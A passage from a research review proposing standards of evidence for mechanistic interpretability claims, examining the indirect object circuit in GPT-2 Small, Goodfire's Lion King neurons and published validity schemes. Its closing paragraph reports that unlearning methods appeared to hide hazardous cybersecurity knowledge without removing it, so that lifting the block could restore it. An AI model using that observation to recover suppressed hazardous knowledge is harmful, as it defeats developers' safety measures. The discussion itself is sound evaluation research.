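where D is the error measure. The task is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the smallest L, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. People with different purposes can choose different tasks, but once they have chosen, the best explanation no longer depends on anyone's taste.

Defining a task does not make it identifiable, because many explanations will share the lowest error if the questions are too few or too easy. More explanations will also fit if researchers allow very flexible ones, as happened when maps matched algorithms to untrained networks. Each added question may require many more interventions. But defining the task lets other people see exactly which questions were used to test a circuit.

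A simple case shows why the choice of questions matters. Take again a network with two pathways, A and B, either of which is enough for some behaviour. Three explanations make these predictions about whether the behaviour survives:

| Intervention | "Only A produces it" | "Only B produces it" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both | No | No | No |
| Remove B, keep A | Yes | No | Yes |
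| Remove A, keep B | No | Yes | Yes |

Removing both pathways doesn't distinguish between any of the explanations, however large the effect. Keeping only A is the usual test of a circuit's faithfulness, and the explanation "only A produces it" passes that test. The last intervention refutes this explanation, but a researcher who stopped looking after finding A has no reason to try it. It therefore helps to write down a rival explanation before choosing the experiments.

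The same approach could rule out some readings of the XOR circuit. If its first neuron computes "not both", swapping the neuron's activity on (0, 0) for its activity on (0, 1) should not change the output. If the neuron computes "neither", its activity on (0, 1) and on (1, 1) should be interchangeable. If both swaps change the output, the later neurons must be using more than two levels of the first neuron's activity, and neither reading is right.

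## Proposed standards of evidence for circuit claims

The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim, and published wording often leaves the claim unclear. For example, swapping a neuron's activity between two inputs can help show whether the neuron computes "neither" or "not both", but it can't show why training produced the neuron.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often claims about the insides of models are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim's method and wording on a three-step scale. The lowest step is association, where two things occur together. The next is intervention, where changing one thing changes the other on average. The highest is the counterfactual, where a change would have led to a different output for one particular input. In about half of the claims, a reader could take the wording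 to be on a higher step than the method. A typical case is using a patching experiment to claim that a component "encodes" something, or that the researchers have found "the circuit".

The one-half figure is rough because Joshi and colleagues had to judge how strong a claim each verb makes, and the researchers who used the verb may have meant something weaker. Readers can't tell what those researchers meant either, so standards of evidence should cover how researchers word their claims as well as what they test.

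### A standard for each kind of claim

The standards in this table are proposals, not established practice. The last column gives wording researchers could still use if they have not run the test.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat the claim | Wording allowed without the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: the behaviour happens in these components | A comparison with a suitable null model, and a count of the candidates, prompts and metrics tried | Matched components do as well, or the same search does as well on shuffled data | "Our search returned these components" |
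| Effect: altering these components changes the behaviour | At least two kinds of intervention, and a content-matched control | Only one kind of intervention has the effect, or activity from other inputs of the same form does no harm | "Zeroing these components lowers the score on these prompts" |
| Computation: these components carry out this algorithm or represent this thing | A named rival, and a prediction, fixed in advance, on which the two accounts differ | The rival's prediction comes true | "The results so far are consistent with this account" |
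| Origin: training produced or kept these components because of what they do | Evidence from training, preferably a run in which the effect no longer helps | The components form as usual in that run | "These components now contribute to the behaviour" |

The dispute over ENCODE is the precedent for the location standard. ENCODE's researchers took biochemical activity as a sign of function before anyone had measured how active useless DNA is. Circuit researchers can measure the equivalent baseline before they publish, but they have to apply the same selection to the null model as to the circuit. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that changing about five neurons in a late layer sometimes flipped a model's decision. Neurons chosen for their large effects will have larger effects than a random sample, whatever they represent. A fairer comparison is with other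 neurons that have equally large effects.

The precedent for the effect standard is research on the zebrafish gene *egfl7*. Researchers had to interfere with the gene in two different ways to learn that related genes could compensate for its loss. When two kinds of intervention on a circuit give conflicting results, the narrow claim about what each intervention did is still true. Zeroing Yavuz's twelve neurons did cut the model's margin on questions about capitals, but that result doesn't support the broader claim that the neurons carry information about capitals.

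A claim about what a circuit computes should be tested against a rival explanation. David Barash's bluebird study lacked such a test, though one more group of nests would have separated his explanation from the obvious alternative. Researchers could meet this standard too easily by choosing a weak rival, so the rival should fit every result already published in support of the favoured account. The prediction should also specify an amount and what would count as failure, as Orzack and Sober asked of optimality models.

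Vilas and colleagues recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. Researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. They can check this by trying the method on a system whose design they already know, such as a transformer that Tracr compiles from written instructions.

Brandon's requirements for explaining an adaptation are the precedent for the origin standard. All the evidence he asked for concerns how the trait evolved, not how useful it is today. Cammarata reports a recent training intervention, the preferred kind of evidence under this standard. Researchers had found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and usually attributed this to a shortage of neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with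 later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the retrained version.

If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained, so this result is good evidence against that explanation for InceptionV1. It doesn't show which of the improvements made the difference. It also depends on people's judgement of what is easy to interpret, so it would help to have people rate neurons from both versions without knowing which version each neuron came from.

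Researchers may use plausibility to think of hypotheses and to decide which to test first, but they should not count it as evidence that an explanation is correct. If two explanations have passed the same tests, researchers should report a tie, even if one is much easier to follow.

### Two circuits judged by the standards

The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small and Goodfire's Lion King neurons are useful cases because the circuit has years of published tests and the neurons have very few.

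| Claim | Indirect object circuit | Lion King neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Better than random circuits, but no harder comparison | Better than random neurons, but no harder comparison |
| Effect | Stands | Stands for one kind of removal |
| Computation | "The repeated name" fails; "mainly its position" needs a new test | Untested |
| Origin | Untested | Untested |

Shi and colleagues showed that the indirect object circuit is more faithful than random circuits, but that is an easy test to pass, and the smaller 13-head version matched the model's score more closely than the full circuit did. No one has yet repeated the entire search on sentences where the name counted as correct is chosen at random, with the MLP blocks included as candidates. Until someone does, the evidence better supports calling it "a circuit for the task" than "the circuit".

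The evidence supports the effect claim about the four S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found large effects both when they mean-ablated the heads and when they patched in activity from sentences of the same form, a content-matched control.

A further question is whether the heads affect only this task. Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 online project for evaluating circuit claims, examines the indirect object circuit in its *Case Study*. The page includes a grid for the effect of removing each of three circuits on each of four tasks, but only one of the twelve cells has a measurement. It also lists related tasks and larger models as untested, although Jack Merullo and colleagues had already tested both in 2023. They found the circuit in GPT-2 Medium and reported that about 78% of its heads overlapped with those for a task about the colours of objects, so the heads are not specific to indirect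 objects.

Wang and colleagues tested the computation claim, that the S-inhibition heads represent the repeated name, against a good alternative explanation, and it failed as a full account. The replacement claim, that these heads mainly signal where the name first occurred, came from the same data, so it needs to be tested on new sentences.

The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted provides a suitable prediction. Suppose researchers write new templates, reverse the position signal and leave the name signal intact. The formula gives a logit difference of

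2.31 × (−1) + 0.99 × (+1) = −1.32

so the model should prefer the wrong name. If the two weights were the other way round, the result would be +1.32 and the model should still prefer the right one. Researchers could publish both numbers, and the error they would accept, before running the experiment.

To support the origin claim, researchers would need to run the retraining experiment, leaving out sentences in which a repeated name is the wrong continuation. For now, they could write that on template sentences, the S-inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, apparently by signalling where it first occurred. They could add that nobody knows why training formed these heads.

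The Lion King neurons have had far fewer tests. Removing the 18 neurons changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and removing random neurons did not. But since Goodfire identified the group with an attribution graph, its neurons were likely to have larger effects than random ones. A better comparison would be to remove 18 neurons that influence the answer just as strongly but whose descriptions don't mention the film. If that also changes the answer to "Simba", the label "Lion King" does not explain the result.

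The group may also be incomplete. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes it more believable that the 18 neurons are related to the film, but less likely that they are the only ones.

Removing the neurons changed the answer, which supports the narrow claim that they affect it. The broader claim, that the neurons' content matters, still needs the content-matched control, which uses a riddle about another film.

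A computation claim needs to be tested against a rival explanation that also predicts "Simba". For example, the neurons might help the model get from Simba to the character who killed his father without representing the film. Researchers could test this by removing the neurons and asking the model a simpler question, such as which film is set in the Pride Lands. The model should do worse on this question if the neurons represent the film, but not if they only help with the later step. This experiment would need only a few runs of the model.

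It would be much harder to test whether training formed the neurons because they helped with text about the film. Few researchers could afford to retrain a 32-billion-parameter model on data that never mentions *The Lion King*. If Alibaba released checkpoints, researchers could at least see whether the neurons began to respond to the film around the time the model learned to answer questions about it.

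### How published schemes compare

Four published schemes for judging explanations like these all separate finding a part from explaining what it does. Vilas and colleagues complain that many researchers treat locating a component with a causal effect as a complete explanation. Their scheme, adapted from neuroscience, calls for descriptions at four levels: the problem the model solves, the steps of the algorithm, the basic operations those steps need, and the parts of the network that carry them out. Findings at one level limit what can be true at another. For example, a proposed algorithm is wrong if the architecture can't perform one of its operations.

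Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* divides the evidence differently. Construct validity concerns whether the claimed thing is a clear, testable concept, and measurement validity whether the instruments are reliable. Internal validity concerns whether the components produce the behaviour, and external validity whether the result holds outside the conditions tested. Interpretive validity concerns whether the account of the circuit goes further than the evidence. Under the project's rule, a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of support. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* adds a rule much like the effect standard, which demotes a causal claim if its effect is an artefact of the ablation method or no different from random controls.

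Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives verdicts on 13 published claims:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Validated within its scope | The account of how a small network adds on a clock face; the theory that small networks pack features into overlapping directions |
| Triangulated (several kinds of evidence agree) | Induction heads |
| Causally suggestive | The indirect object, greater-than and docstring circuits, and four others |
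| Proposed | Features from sparse autoencoders; concepts that a probe can read; circuits for gender bias |

The order is sensible, but the project applies its own rules inconsistently, so its list of criteria is more useful than its verdicts. *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the top verdict, but two claims in the table have that verdict. *The Five Validity Types* also ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", while Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* ranks it above. The page on the indirect object circuit gives 87% both as the share of performance that the circuit keeps by itself and as the loss when researchers remove it, although these are different measurements.

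The schemes also disagree in ways that would change a verdict, including about plausibility. Mechanistic Validity includes "narrative coherence" among its criteria for interpretive validity. The indirect object circuit scores well on this criterion and badly on ruling out alternatives, yet the project rates its interpretive validity "strong" overall. By the project's own rule about the weakest support, the rating should be weak. A coherent story has made up for a missing test, which is what Gould and Lewontin complained about.

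Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a better argument for giving some weight to the qualities of an explanation. In their explanatory virtues framework, they treat simplicity and a high prior probability as signs of truth, alongside accuracy and success on new data. This is compatible with the proposed standards if researchers count such qualities only in the probability they assign to an explanation before testing it, and don't let them make up for a failed or missing test.

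One of their virtues would also have helped with the bluebirds. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they say that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability of the observations if the explanation is true. Adding a clause about scarce mates reconciled Barash's account with the eastern bluebirds at the cost of a few words, so the account was easy to vary. Applying the formula to circuits would require an agreed measure of complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there isn't one yet.

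The schemes also conflict when several tasks share the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that unify many behaviours, and criticise circuit research for studying one circuit at a time. Mechanistic Validity calls for evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. The overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between two tasks meets the first standard but not the second. Which standard is right depends on the claim. The overlap is evidence against calling the shared heads a mechanism for indirect objects, but it supports the claim that they perform a more general step that both tasks require.

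A third conflict concerns necessity. Mechanistic Validity counts a circuit as necessary if ablating it makes the model perform worse. Joshi and colleagues hold that ablation shows only an average effect, whereas necessity is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened on a particular input. The distinction is important in medicine, where nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. It matters less in a neural network, because researchers can run the same prompt twice and change only one component. They still have to say what they hold fixed, because other components may compensate for the change, an effect called self-repair.

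None of the four schemes has a separate standard for origin claims. Vilas and colleagues mention a suggestion to add levels for how a system learns and evolves, but leave it to future work because training and evolution differ so much. Mechanistic Validity lists the training history of the indirect object circuit as unknown, but has no criterion for claims about it. The omission matters because it is easy to add phrases such as "exists to" and "is for" to an account of what a component does now.

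More formal schemes may eventually make computation claims easier to compare. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) uses axioms to define what counts as a valid interpretation. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, point out that researchers have no shared formal way to write down what a circuit computes. Without one, it can be hard to tell whether two accounts conflict or describe the same computation differently, as happened with the networks that combine permutations.

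### Objections to strict standards

Strict standards could discourage exploratory work. Researchers often have to study a network for a long time before they know which question to ask, and requiring them to name a rival in advance would make little sense at that stage. The proposed standards apply only to what researchers write about their exploration, and the last column of the table gives them something accurate to write from the start. Biologists accept how-possibly explanations as respectable, and Vilas and colleagues similarly defend "mechanistic sketches", explanations with acknowledged gaps that guide later research.

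However, a label such as "exploratory" is easily lost. Cammarata calls *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* an informal essay and a working hypothesis, but its title states the hypothesis as a fact, and most people will repeat the title. Mechanistic Validity addresses this problem with a format for verdicts. Each verdict specifies the component, what it does, the model and task, the strength of the evidence and the level of description. If the evidence is partial, the verdict must also include what remains unaddressed. *Verdict Anatomy* explains that this is to prevent "silent upgrading by selective citation". Putting the untested part in the same sentence as the result makes it harder to quote the result alone.

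Reviewers may still come to treat "untested" as a fault and reject early findings that would have been useful. Journals and conferences could reduce that risk by judging exploratory papers on whether they propose a claim worth testing, and by publishing later tests of those claims whatever the result.

The computation required is a more serious objection for large models, but the amount varies greatly between claims. A content-matched control for the Lion King neurons might take a hundred extra runs on other riddles, which is far less work than making an attribution graph. Repeating a whole search on shuffled data takes more computation. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffled searches in addition to the real one, for a total of 20 searches, and a threshold of 0.01 requires a total of at least 100. Researchers can reduce the computation by using a faster search,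 as long as they use the same one on the real data.

Some evidence is impractical to obtain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour using an explanation to prove how accurate a model is, but say that nobody knows how to get useful proofs for much larger models. Mechanistic Validity, in its *Verdict Tier 5*, describes a complete account of a circuit in a real model as expensive and technically difficult. The proposed standards require neither, but they do require evidence from training before a claim about how a circuit originated. For the largest models, only the companies that train them can provide this evidence. Outsiders can run the experiment on a smaller model and limit the claim to that model. A claim remains untested even when nobody is able to run the test.

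Other researchers object that much of this is unnecessary when the aim is to predict or control a model. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks whose success would help with a larger goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks. This is right for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anyone using such a detector needs to know how often it is wrong on new text. Evidence that the neurons "represent harm" is necessary only if someone claims that they do.

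Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task may not last when conditions change. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. A good result on the chosen task gives reason for confidence elsewhere only if it rules out explanations under which the method would work on that task but fail where it matters.

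Shone and Dunlap also studied attempts to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored worse on a test of that knowledge, but when Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons, they found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The lower score is enough for a developer who needs only that, but one who wants to release the model and say that the knowledge is gone is making a claim about what the model contains. The obvious alternative is that the knowledge is still there but blocked, in which case someone who removes the block could get the answers back.
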